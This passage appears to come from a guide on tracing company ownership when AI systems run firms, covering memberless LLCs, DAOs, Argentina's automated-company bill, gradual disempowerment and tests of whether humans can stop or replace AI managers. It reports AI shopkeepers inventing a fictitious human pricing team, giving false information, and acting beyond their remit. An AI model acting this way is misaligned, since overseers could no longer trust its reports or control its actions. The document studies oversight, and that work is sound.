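This can hide a large block of votes. Suppose one manager runs twenty funds, each with 0.75 per cent of Operator. The register would show twenty shareholders below 1 per cent, but one firm would decide how to cast 15 per cent of the votes. If 70 per cent of the shares voted, Middle and the manager together would have 45 of the 70 points and win. Without the manager, Middle would need more than 5 points from other investors.

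Accounts may not reveal this either. Under IFRS 10, the manager of an ordinary regulated fund is usually an agent, so the manager doesn't control the fund or include it in its own accounts. But the manager still decides how the fund votes at Operator. The accounting test is about who benefits from the decisions, so an investigator who wants to know who makes them should record the manager separately.

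An asset manager could give an AI system anything from a minor role in voting to complete authority:

- In *advice*, the system reads the documents and recommends a vote, but a person decides.
- In *default voting*, the system's choice goes through unless a person changes it before the deadline.
- In a *final decision*, the system casts the vote and nobody reviews it first.

The difference between advice and default voting may be small in practice. Suppose a manager votes on 20,000 proposals a year and its staff change 40 of the system's choices. The staff may have read every recommendation and agreed with nearly all of them, or looked at only 50. The votes would be the same either way, so to tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how long staff spent on each proposal, what they read and whether they could change a vote in time.

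Even if a system makes the final decision, the fund still owns the shares, and the manager has the contractual authority to vote them and can usually take the decision back. But if several managers used the same system, their funds might vote alike without any agreement between them. An investigator looking for shareholders who act together would then need to ask what software they use as well as whether they have spoken to one another.

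### A supplier's veto at Operator

Suppose Operator has agreed, in its contract with its software supplier, not to replace the AI system without the supplier's consent. The share register doesn't change. Middle still has 30 per cent of Operator's votes, and Ana is still entitled to 7.2 per cent of its profits. The supplier doesn't appear in the register because it owns no shares.

The supplier's veto limits the board's freedom to decide who or what runs the business. Middle might still be able to choose Operator's directors, but the old contract would bind any new directors. Under IFRS 10, hiring or dismissing a service provider can be a decision about relevant activities, and choosing the system that makes most of Operator's business decisions probably is one. A right to block such decisions can stop another investor from controlling a company, even if the holder can't make those decisions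 itself. The veto could therefore weaken Ana's claim to control Operator without making the supplier its controller.

How much control the veto gives the supplier depends on the rest of the contract. If Operator's board can set the system's goals, limit its spending and switch it off, the veto may do little more than protect the supplier's income. The supplier has much more power if it alone can change the system's instructions and the contract has no end date, because it would then direct many of the activities that affect Operator's profits. If it also earned a fee on every transaction, its returns would depend on those activities.

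The supplier might reply that it is only an agent, running the system for Operator's benefit. That would be easy to accept if Operator could dismiss the supplier at any time without giving a reason. But the veto takes away that right, so an accountant would have to look at the supplier's fee, its discretion and Operator's other rights before deciding whether it is an agent.

Operator could also break the contract and pay compensation. If that cost $50,000, the veto would be a minor obstacle, but few boards would consider paying more than the company is worth. Even without a veto, the supplier could keep its position if no other system could do the work, or if only the supplier had the records needed to move to a new one. IFRS 10 doesn't treat that kind of dependence as control by itself, but the dependence would make the board's right to replace the system much less useful.

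The investigator should keep Ana's 30 and 7.2 per cent in the file and add the supplier's name, the decisions it can block, and the date the contract ends. She should also note who can change the system's instructions, since the supplier may have that power even if the contract doesn't mention it.

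## Recording chains that end without a human owner

Ana's name goes at the top of the investigator's file because she is a person nobody else controls. If she sold her 60 per cent of Holding to a government or to thousands of small investors, or gave it to a body that has no owners, the rest of the chain would stay the same, but the investigator would have no human owner to name.

An owner with most of the votes can usually replace a company's managers and has a large say in whether the company continues to exist. When a chain ends without such a person, the investigator should find out who has those two powers. An entry that reads "owner: none" is nearly useless by itself, because it could describe either a closely supervised charity or a company run by software that nobody watches.

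### Governments and scattered shareholders

La Porta and colleagues sorted ultimate owners into five types: families or individuals, the state, widely held financial institutions, other widely held corporations, and a mixed group that included cooperatives and voting trusts. They gave the state its own category because politicians can use a company for political ends while the public pays for the losses.

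Suppose a finance ministry buys Ana's stake. Naming "the state" as the controller would be correct but vague, because the minister might decide how to vote the shares, or the law might leave that to an investment fund with its own board. The investigator should record which office casts the votes and who appoints its head, since an election could change the person in charge without any shares changing hands. If Holding were a Delaware corporation, its board would normally have to propose dissolving it, but the ministry's 60 per cent would then be enough to approve the proposal.

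If Ana sold to thousands of small investors instead, the search would end at Holding. La Porta and colleagues left open whether to call the companies below such a holder widely held or controlled by its managers. The investigator can avoid choosing by writing that no shareholder has more than 1 per cent of Holding and that Holding's board decides how to vote its shares in Middle, then listing the directors. That covers both the investors, who have enough votes to replace the board but would have to organise first, and the directors, who vote the shares until then.

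The second half of that entry becomes more important if AI systems also run Holding. If the file lists Holding only as "widely held", readers have no reason to ask how its directors reach their decisions. The investors could still vote those directors out, but under Delaware law they couldn't dissolve Holding against the board's wishes unless every shareholder agreed in writing, which thousands of strangers are unlikely to do.

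### Foundations and purpose trusts

A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it. In the Netherlands, for example, a foundation's articles set out how it fills its board, and board members often choose their successors. The board can usually dissolve the foundation. A court can dismiss a board member if the public prosecutor or an interested party asks it to.

If Ana gave her Holding shares to a foundation like this and chaired its board, she might still choose Holding's directors. Her cash-flow rights throughout the chain would fall to zero, and her name would disappear from Holding's register. An investigator who stopped at the foundation's name would miss that she was still in charge.

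A *purpose trust* is similar, except that trustees hold the property and must use it for a stated purpose. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who misbehaves, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, therefore allows the trust document to name someone to enforce the trust, or a court to appoint someone if the document doesn't.

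In 2022, the owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares, 2 per cent of the stock, to a purpose trust. They gave the other 98 per cent, which has no votes, to a nonprofit organisation. Anyone who ranked the holders by their share of the stock would wrongly name the nonprofit as the controller.

For a trust, the investigator needs to know who the trustees are, who appoints them, who can enforce the trust's terms and who can change them. The trustees may keep their power only as long as somebody else allows it, as with Anthropic's trust.

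### Companies with no members

Foundations and trusts have no owners, but people still run them. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no owners and no people running it. The company buys back all its shares until it has no shareholders. It then automates its work until it has no employees, and finally computers replace its managers. The company still owns property and makes contracts.

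Dan-Cohen imagined such a company as a thought experiment, to test the common idea that a company's rights are really the rights of the people in it. If we can still make sense of this company suing a customer over an unpaid bill, that idea can't fully explain a company's rights. He thought an organisation was more like an intelligent machine than like a person or a crowd.

Ordinary company law would obstruct the first step. A company generally can't vote its own shares, so once it had bought the last one, nobody could elect directors. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a method he thought was easier, using a *limited liability company* (LLC). This is a type of American company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern set out the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014)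 and developed it in later work.

Applied to Ana, it would go like this:

1. Ana forms an LLC called Keeper and becomes its only member.
2. She transfers her 60 per cent of Holding to Keeper, along with an AI system.
3. She writes an operating agreement under which Keeper does whatever the system decides and continues even if it has no members.
4. She withdraws, leaving Keeper with no members.

Keeper would now have 60 per cent of the votes at Holding, and an AI system would decide how to cast them. In the original chain, AI systems run the company at the bottom and human shareholders elect the boards above it. Here an AI system would also choose Holding's board, and the small investors with the other 40 per cent could not outvote it.

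The legal argument depends on whether Keeper could still exist after the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another model law for American states, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule. The Act lists the provisions that an operating agreement can't change, and this one isn't on the list. In Delaware, an LLC without members dissolves unless someone continues it or joins as a new member within 90 days, or within another period set by the agreement. That wording implies that a member will eventually join, but it seems to let the agreement set a very long period.

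If a state blocked memberless companies altogether, Bayern suggested that two LLCs could own each other, much like the self-owning loops of ordinary companies.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading and argued that courts were unlikely to accept it. Legislators wrote these statutes for businesses with members, and a judge may well refuse to treat an omission from a list as permission for something as strange as a company without members. The operating agreement is also an agreement among the members, so once the last one leaves, it is unclear who could amend it or enforce it against the company.

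Scherer's prediction of what a court would do seems the better one. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and the uniform act's main grounds for asking a court to dissolve an LLC, such as unlawful activity, require an application by a member. Keeper has no members. The state's registry could still dissolve Keeper for failing to pay a fee or file a report, and unpaid creditors might force it into bankruptcy. If its software paid every bill and filed every form on time, Keeper might last for years before anybody tested whether it was lawful.

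In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's argument as proof that an algorithm could control a legal entity. He argued that the danger extended far beyond LLCs, because most types of company in most countries could come under an algorithm's exclusive control. A company can move to another jurisdiction if the law changes, and governments compete for the fees that companies bring. He expected algorithm-controlled entities to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is the greatest advantage.

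LoPucki added that governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register. That was fair in 2018. Britain has since begun checking the identities of the people on its register, while the American government has exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. Someone choosing where to set up Keeper would probably prefer the American rules.

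### Decentralised autonomous organisations

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) runs at least partly on a *protocol*, a set of rules written as software and stored on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record shared across many computers. Members of a DAO usually hold digital tokens that let them vote on proposals. In some DAOs, the software carries out approved proposals automatically.

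A DAO may look like the end of a chain when it isn't. If one holder has 300,000 of a million tokens and only 500,000 are normally voted, that holder casts 60 per cent of the votes and will usually win. The investigator should treat tokens like shares and keep tracing their owners, although a blockchain generally records addresses instead of names. She should also ask who has the passwords, or *keys*, that allow changes to the software, because a programmer with the only set may have more power than all the token holders combined.

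The law may treat an unregistered DAO as a partnership, which could make its members personally liable for its debts. In 2023 a federal court in California allowed such a claim to proceed against people who held voting tokens in the bZx DAO, after a theft of about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC, which protects its members from this liability. A DAO registered this way dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

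The table brings together what to look for in each case:

| End of the chain | Who can replace those in charge | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|
| State | The government or legislature; voters, at elections | Nobody in the ordinary sense, though the state can sell or close its companies |
| Widely held company | Shareholders, if enough of them vote together | Usually the board and a majority of the votes |
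| Foundation | Often the existing board; sometimes a court | Usually the board; sometimes a court |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names; a court | Whoever the document names; a court |
| Memberless company | Nobody under its own rules, unless the founder gave someone the power | A registry, or a court if someone can bring a case |
| DAO | Token holders, or whoever holds the keys | Token holders, if the protocol allows it; the law, if the DAO has registered |

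### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a bill that he said would make such companies respectable. According to CNA, he wrote in the Financial Times that companies could operate without human staff and rely on AI agents or robots to "exercise independent judgment". He called these companies non-human corporations.

Milei's government sent the bill, a complete new company law, to Congress on 29 May. Its file number is PE-193/26, according to the Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*. Article 14, as quoted in Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026), creates the *automated company*, which needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Articles 258 to 265 create a type of company for DAOs.

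Under the bill, the company would own the property and owe the debts, as companies do now, and the AI system would not become a legal person. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already existed in some forms and gave the example of supermarkets without cashiers. By that standard, the new category is based on how a company does its work and has little to do with who controls it.

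Reports disagree about how many humans the bill requires. CNA reported in early July that an automated company must have a human administrator to oversee its operations, and that administrators who use AI to make decisions must still supervise the outcome. *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, published by iProfesional, reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing AI agents to sit on boards in place of people. Later amendments can't explain the difference, because Patricia Bullrich, the government's leader in the Senate, announced only in August that she wanted to require responsible humans. The text is clearer for DAOs, since article 260 requires their administrative body to consist of human beings.

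The sources also disagree about owners. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes human shareholders as optional and says that a company could have no shareholders at all. The May draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines a company as one or more persons who commit to making contributions, so someone has to put in money at the start. That could presumably be another company, which would make human shareholders optional in one sense, but a company that never had any shareholder wouldn't fit the definition.

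Stanciuc reports that a DAO would also need a human representative to sign documents and a human promoter to set it up. The promoter would have unlimited liability for obligations from the formation period. Registration would end that liability, and with it the promoter's role, just as the DAO began normal business. The bill also requires a DAO to identify its token holders. Milei's office told CNA that anonymous DAOs could continue to operate outside the new law, but without its benefits.

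### Who answers for an automated company?

Under the original text, an automated company uses its own assets to pay for any damage its systems cause. If it had $1 million and its systems caused $5 million of damage, the victims would be at least $4 million short unless they could also hold a person liable. Ordinary companies have limited liability too, but their employees and managers can sometimes be sued or prosecuted for what they did. If an AI system made the decision, there may be no person to sue or prosecute.

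More than thirty organisations asked Argentina's Senate to delete the articles on automated companies and DAOs. They warned that a legal representative would be formally responsible for decisions that software had made, according to C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs*. Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor told senators the law could hold nobody responsible without an identifiable human being, and that the country's main industrial association also wanted both types of company dropped.

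These objections call for somewhat different remedies. Requiring every company to name a human would satisfy the judge and the prosecutor, at least formally, but it would do little about a representative who takes the blame for a system he can't change. The Buenos Aires researchers also argued that the people responsible for a company may spend less on supervising its automated decisions if they are too far removed from the consequences.

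The historian Yuval Noah Harari also replied to Milei in the Financial Times. He argued that AI corporations could become experts in finding legal loopholes and would be hard to deter from crime, because the threat of prison means nothing to an AI system. La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026) summarises his article. His argument applies most strongly to a company like Keeper, which has no humans. Where the law requires a human administrator, prison could still deter that person, but that only helps if the administrator can stop the system.

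Milei had argued in his own column against excessive preventive regulation, and his government has kept to that view. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, said in October that the state would regulate if a problem arose. He also said that operation would be autonomous and supervision human, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this. This arrangement is much less radical than a non-human corporation, and it leaves open what an administrator would have to do to count as supervising.

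The bill had not become law by early December 2026, as far as published reports show. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that senators had resumed committee work on it after a pause. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that Bullrich's promised changes to require human representatives had still not appeared when campaigners later wrote to her. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) did not include the companies bill among the measures it reported from a long Senate session in late November.

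The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, has a rival proposal, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, but according to its summary, it would set rules on identifying the real owners and on human responsibility.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Argentina's bill deals with how much of a company can be run by software. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, starts instead with the AI system and examines how a court can tell which system caused some damage and whose it was.

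In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with systems from several other companies. Months later, federal agents arrive because one of the copies or other systems had connected to a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection. It isn't obvious whether the user has dealt with one AI agent or dozens.

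Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* means connecting each AI action to a human who is responsible for it, much as banks must connect each account to a customer. *Thick identity* means telling AI agents apart from one another, so that each one the law recognises is a lasting unit with consistent goals. They think the law will need thick identity because AI systems make many decisions that no human reviews. Taking resources away from the right AI agent might change those decisions when penalising the owner is not enough.

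The proposed *Algorithmic Corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like any company, it can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, which its human owner first gives to an AI manager. The manager can then give other systems limited permissions, such as a right to spend up to $500. Anything done without the certificate doesn't legally count as an act of the A-corp.

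This deals with thin identity fairly directly. Someone who signs a contract with an A-corp can look up the certificate to find the owner. The owner would be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The argument about thick identity is more speculative. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and an A-corp's assets would provide them. A system that controlled those assets would lose by sharing them with systems with different goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect each A-corp to end up under the control of systems with the same goals. A court could then fine the A-corp and expect its behaviour to change, without working out how many AI systems were inside.

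This partly answers Harari, since losing money could deter a system that prison can't. But it depends on AI systems pursuing fairly stable goals and responding sensibly to penalties, and a badly designed system might do neither. The prediction that systems would sort themselves into A-corps by their goals is also untested.

Requiring human owners would bring back the problems of tracing. If Operator were an A-corp, thousands of people would own small stakes in it, most of them through Middle or Holding. A law on A-corps would have to specify whether the responsible humans were Ana, Middle's directors or all the investors. Recording an owner's name also wouldn't show that the owner understood what the A-corp was doing, which is why Arbel and colleagues want thick identity as well.

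Existing law would need to change first. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues also doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they propose a registry and legal requirements to use it.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems themselves. Idaho's 2022 law prohibits granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, natural features or inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

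Under these laws, Ana couldn't leave her Holding shares to an AI system. An investigator who found an AI system's name in a list of shareholders would know that either the entry was wrong or some person or company legally owned the shares.

The laws have much less effect on Keeper because it is an LLC. An LLC is already a legal person, so Keeper's AI system doesn't need to be one. Utah has denied legal personhood to AI systems, but it also passed a law in 2023 that lets DAOs register as legal entities.

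A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers. That comes closer to the problem, but the software in Keeper wouldn't need to own anything or hold office. It would only need an operating agreement requiring the company to follow its decisions. A law aimed at Keeper would have to require every company to have a human member or manager, and dissolve any company that lost its last one.

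### Four endings to record

The investigator can put the end of a chain into one of four groups, whatever kind of body is at the top. The hardest to tell apart are a human who manages the company and one who is there only to take responsibility. Both may have the same job title and public register entry. The senior manager whom a bank names when it can't find an owner could also be either. If the investigator can't tell which role the person has, she should record that and not choose between them.

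| Ending | Example | Who can replace those in charge | Who can dissolve the body at the top | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner | Ana, with 60 per cent of Holding | Ana, by electing Holding's board | Usually Holding's board and Ana's majority | Her name, her stakes and the threshold |
| Human manager only | The board of a foundation that holds Ana's former shares | The board itself, or a court | The board, or a court | The managers' names, who appoints them and who can overrule them |
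| Human named for liability only | A representative who signs for an automated company but can't change its systems | Whoever can change the systems or appoint someone else, if anyone can | Depends on the company's rules; the representative may have no say | The person's name, what they are liable for and the powers they lack |
| No human | Keeper, after Ana has withdrawn | Nobody under its own rules | A registry, or a court if someone can bring a case | The system that decides, the document that gives it authority, the last human member and the date that person left |

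## Testing whether humans still control an AI-run firm

Ana's chain ends with a human owner, but her name in the file shows only that she holds certain rights. It doesn't show whether she, or anyone else, could make Operator do something its AI systems wouldn't otherwise do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could matter for a whole economy. It argues that humans could lose control to AI slowly, without any AI system trying to seize power, whereas most accounts describe a sudden takeover. Companies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work and judgement. If AI systems do more of that work, they will need people less. A company that keeps strict human oversight may also lose business to a rival that lets its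 AI systems decide, so even owners who want to stay in charge will feel pressure to give up control.

In the milder version of this scenario, people still own capital and live well from it, but they have less and less say in economic decisions. In an ownership chain, they would keep their cash-flow rights and, on paper, their control rights, so a share register would show nothing unusual.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will improve without interruption. If progress stalled, people might keep much of the work. That makes these scenarios less certain for the economy as a whole, but an investigator can test a single firm such as Operator without predicting how AI will develop.

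Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. They don't explain how to calculate either figure, and there seems to be no standard measure of whether humans control a particular firm, so the procedure below is partly a proposal. Its first step, tracing formal rights, is established practice. The rest builds on the accounting standard IFRS 10, under which a right counts only if its holder could use it in practice. The four tests, the ways of combining their results and the economy-wide indicator extend these ideas to AI-run firms, and nobody has yet tried them on real companies.

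### From a formal right to a practical test

The investigator works in three steps:

1. Trace the votes and other rights up the chain to people, and record the threshold and rule used.
2. At each link, find out who decides how to use those rights. It may be a director who reads the papers, a director who accepts whatever a system recommends, or the system itself.
3. Test whether a human at that link can learn what is happening below, give an instruction, stop an action and replace the AI system, all in time to make a difference.

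The link between Operator's board and the AI systems that run its business does not appear in any share register. The investigator should test it like the other links.

What counts as "in time" depends on the business. If Operator's systems commit the company to $50,000 of new spending a day and the board needs 30 days to switch them off, the company will have committed to another $1.5 million by then.

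| Test | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Logs of decisions, checked against bank statements and deliveries | The system may write its own logs |
| Instruct | Proposals that people refused or changed, and what the system did next | People may refuse only trivial proposals |
| Stop | Unannounced override drills, timed from the order to the halt | A drill may cover only one of several systems |
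| Replace | Exit fees, a quotation from another supplier, a trial week without the system | The replacement plan may exist only on paper |

A director who refuses very few proposals may not be reading them. With the company's permission, the investigator can test this by planting errors in some proposals. If 20 of 1,000 proposals contain planted errors and the director stops 14 of those 20, the director has caught 70 per cent of the bad proposals.

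A few successful drills are weak evidence that an off switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row.

### Shops run by AI systems

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, have let AI systems run small businesses, which provides some evidence on these tests. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a shop.

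For the second phase, the shop got newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The shopkeeping system still could not make payments, so it needed a person for every purchase.

Seymour Cash was supposed to impose some discipline on the shopkeeping system. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, which would look like active supervision in a log, but it approved about eight times as many. Both systems were also willing to agree on a fixed price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A second AI system is therefore weak evidence of supervision unless it can catch mistakes that the first one misses.

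People could still take back control when they needed to. After employees persuaded the shopkeeping system that one of them had won an election for chief executive, the experimenters gave the post back to Seymour Cash.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of technology companies. Together they sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. During a "happy hour", one system offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that the orders it had taken would bring in $40 and cost about $493,000 to fill. It cancelled orders only after someone questioned whether it could afford the offer and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

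Andon Labs' staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all of the systems' reasoning and tool use. The company added AI overseers, but they saw only short stretches of messages and often couldn't check whether a statement was true. A human reviewer stopped one system from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask about licensing its algorithms, which was well outside the business of running a vending machine.

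Some of the systems also gave false accounts of how people supervised them. When a staff member asked one system who made sure prices were fair, it described a fictitious pricing team of four, with names and job titles, and said that at least two of them reviewed every change. An investigator who relied on that answer would have recorded a review process that did not exist.

In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI system called Luna in charge of a physical shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two employees to manage. The founders say they monitor every interaction.

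When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, the reply was a post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, which contains no logs. It states that orders and staff schedules went ahead without prior human approval, while problems such as a broken checkout went to "the Board". That may be accurate, but OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of reported incidents, records that Luna gave false information about the store. An investigator would want to see the bank statements. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna decided in August to dismiss an employee.

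Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where a system called Mona runs nearly everything except making the coffee. Fortune (2026) reports that one founder describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers". But Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes Andon Labs as saying it would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary. Both statements can be true, because Mona decided the salary and people kept the power to change it.

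The baristas had less power over purchases. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and that staff began displaying its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They could see what the system was buying only after it had spent the money.

The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). By November it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of them the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). The San Francisco shop was also losing money fast in September, according to a local news report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

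These losses make the shops easier to control, because Andon Labs could close either one by refusing to pay its bills. A profitable firm wouldn't need its founders' money, so the trials probably make AI-run firms look easier to stop than successful ones would be. The trials also provide little evidence of how well people supervise automated decisions in general, since they mostly record mistakes that someone noticed. Planting errors would better show how many go unnoticed.

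### The same shares with a different voter

Suppose people vote at every company in Ana's chain. She reads in a monthly report that Operator's systems plan to sign a ten-year warehouse lease, and she thinks the rent is too high. She complains to Holding's directors, who speak to Middle's directors, who speak to Operator's board. The board orders the systems not to sign. Operator has rehearsed this, so the order takes effect within an hour. Another supplier has agreed to take over in ten days if the systems need replacing.

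Each board listens to the shareholders above it partly because they might vote it out. If holders of 70 per cent of the shares vote, Holding can remove Middle's board by itself, but Middle would need the support of some small investors to remove Operator's. Ana is therefore likely, but not certain, to get her way at Operator.

Now suppose Holding's previous board let an AI system vote Holding's shares in Middle. Middle's online meetings accept Holding's votes only with a digital key, which only the system has. The system's supplier has closed, nobody at Holding can change the system's instructions, and getting a court to order a new key would take two years. Ana can still elect Holding's directors, and they can tell the system how to vote, but they can't make it comply and they can't cast the votes themselves.

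| | People vote Holding's shares | An AI system votes them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's stake in Holding | 60% | 60% |
| Ana's cash-flow rights in Operator | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Ana's votes in Operator, by the weakest-link rule | 30% | 30% |
| Can Holding's directors learn how it will vote? | Yes | Only afterwards |
| Can they give an instruction? | Yes | Yes, but the system may ignore it |
| Can they stop a vote? | Yes | No |
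| Can they replace whoever votes? | Yes, at their next meeting | Not for two years |

The first three rows are the same in both cases, so you can't detect the change from ownership records alone. But Ana no longer has dependable influence below Holding.

Humans still have some control of Operator. Its directors can stop its systems within an hour, and Middle's directors decide how Middle votes when those directors are elected. But an AI system now casts the largest block of votes on whether Middle's directors keep their jobs. Small investors could outvote it only if more than two-thirds of their shares in Middle were voted the other way. The investigator should record that people control Operator's daily business for now, and that this could change after Middle's next annual meeting.

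If the supplier were still in business and its staff could change the system's instructions, Ana would have lost control to other people. The investigator could still name them, and a court could order them to act.

### Combining the results for each link

Suppose drills show that each of the three links between Ana and Operator passes on an instruction correctly 90 per cent of the time. Applying the weakest-link idea gives the whole chain a score of 90 per cent. But if the links fail independently, all three work only

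0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73 per cent of the time.

The minimum is suitable when the narrowest point limits how much can get through. Abeltino and colleagues describe a network measure of this kind, in which the capacity of a path depends on its weakest tie. An instruction, however, can fail at any link, so each added link is another risk. A chain of three links that each work 90 per cent of the time is less reliable than a single such link, but the minimum gives both the same score.

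Multiplying can also be wrong if the companies use the same software. The product assumes that a failure at Holding makes a failure at Middle no more likely, whereas a faulty update could disable both at once. The table compares the two formulas with how often the whole chain would really work:

| Situation | Each link works | Minimum | Product | All three work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 90% | 90% | 73% | 73% |
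| Shared software, and the links always fail together | 90% | 90% | 73% | 90% |
| Independent failures, plus a shared fault that disables all three links one time in five | 72% | 72% | 37% | 58% |

When the links always fail together, the minimum is right and the product is too low. In the last row, the shared fault lowers both figures, and neither is right because the minimum leaves out the separate failures at the other links and the product includes the shared fault three times.

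A chain can never be more reliable than its least reliable link, so the minimum is the best possible case. The worst case is lower than the product. If the three links never failed at the same time, one of them would be failing 30 per cent of the time, and the chain would work only 70 per cent of the time.

Shared software weakens backups more, because it can make them fail together. Suppose Operator's board has two ways to stop its systems, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, the figure stays at 90 per cent. Seymour Cash, as a check on the shopkeeping system, had much the same weakness.

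The investigator can avoid choosing a formula by testing the whole chain at once. Ana gives an instruction, and the investigator records whether Operator carries it out and how long that takes. Testing each link separately is still useful for finding where an instruction got lost.

Delays, by contrast, add up along the chain. If Ana had to replace Holding's board, which then had to replace Middle's, which then had to replace Operator's, and each change took 30 days, she would wait 90 days.

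### Owners have long relied on managers

Owners left decisions to managers long before AI, so it's reasonable to ask why an AI manager needs special tests. In 1929 the typical shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad had almost no influence over how it ran its trains. If that was acceptable, Ana's weak influence over an AI manager may be acceptable too.

The four tests don't count delegation as a loss of control, as long as the owner can find out what the manager is doing and step in when she wants to. An AI system might be easier to remove than a person. Colonel Stewart used Standard Oil of Indiana's proxy machinery to fight for his job. As of August 2025, Andon Labs had seen no AI system refuse maintenance or a shutdown. But those systems were running vending machines, and the people who could shut them down were watching closely.

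An AI-run firm should therefore be compared with a similar firm run by humans, not with an imaginary owner who controls everything. If owners of human-run firms fail the replacement test just as often, AI isn't the cause of the failures.

But when the owner of a human-run firm loses control, another person has it. If Rockefeller had lost to Stewart, Stewart would still have been in charge, and he would have needed other people to carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for cooperation protects people even when formal controls are weak, because workers can strike and officials can refuse an order. When an AI system votes Holding's shares, Ana loses control without a rival or manager gaining it, because no person decides how to cast the votes. The history of delegation is therefore a good answer to the complaint that owners have lost power, but not to the worry that no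 person has it.

### Filling gaps with agent identifiers

The minutes of Middle's annual meeting would show that Holding cast 40 per cent of the votes, but probably not whether a director or an AI system decided how to cast them.

An identifier for each AI system could supply this information. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp's digital certificate mainly to settle who is liable, but companies could extend the idea to shareholder votes. Companies would then record which system and version cast each vote, who authorized it to vote, whether a person approved the vote, and when.

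With such records, an investigator could count the votes that no person had approved. She could also see whether Holding and Middle used the same system, which she would need to know before multiplying their scores. If a company claimed to have replaced its system, she could check the claim against the date on which the identifier changed.

The records would be less useful if an AI system could act through a director's account, because its decisions would look like the director's own. They also couldn't show whether a director who approved a vote had understood it. At Holding, they would show that an AI system was voting but wouldn't give anyone the key to stop it.

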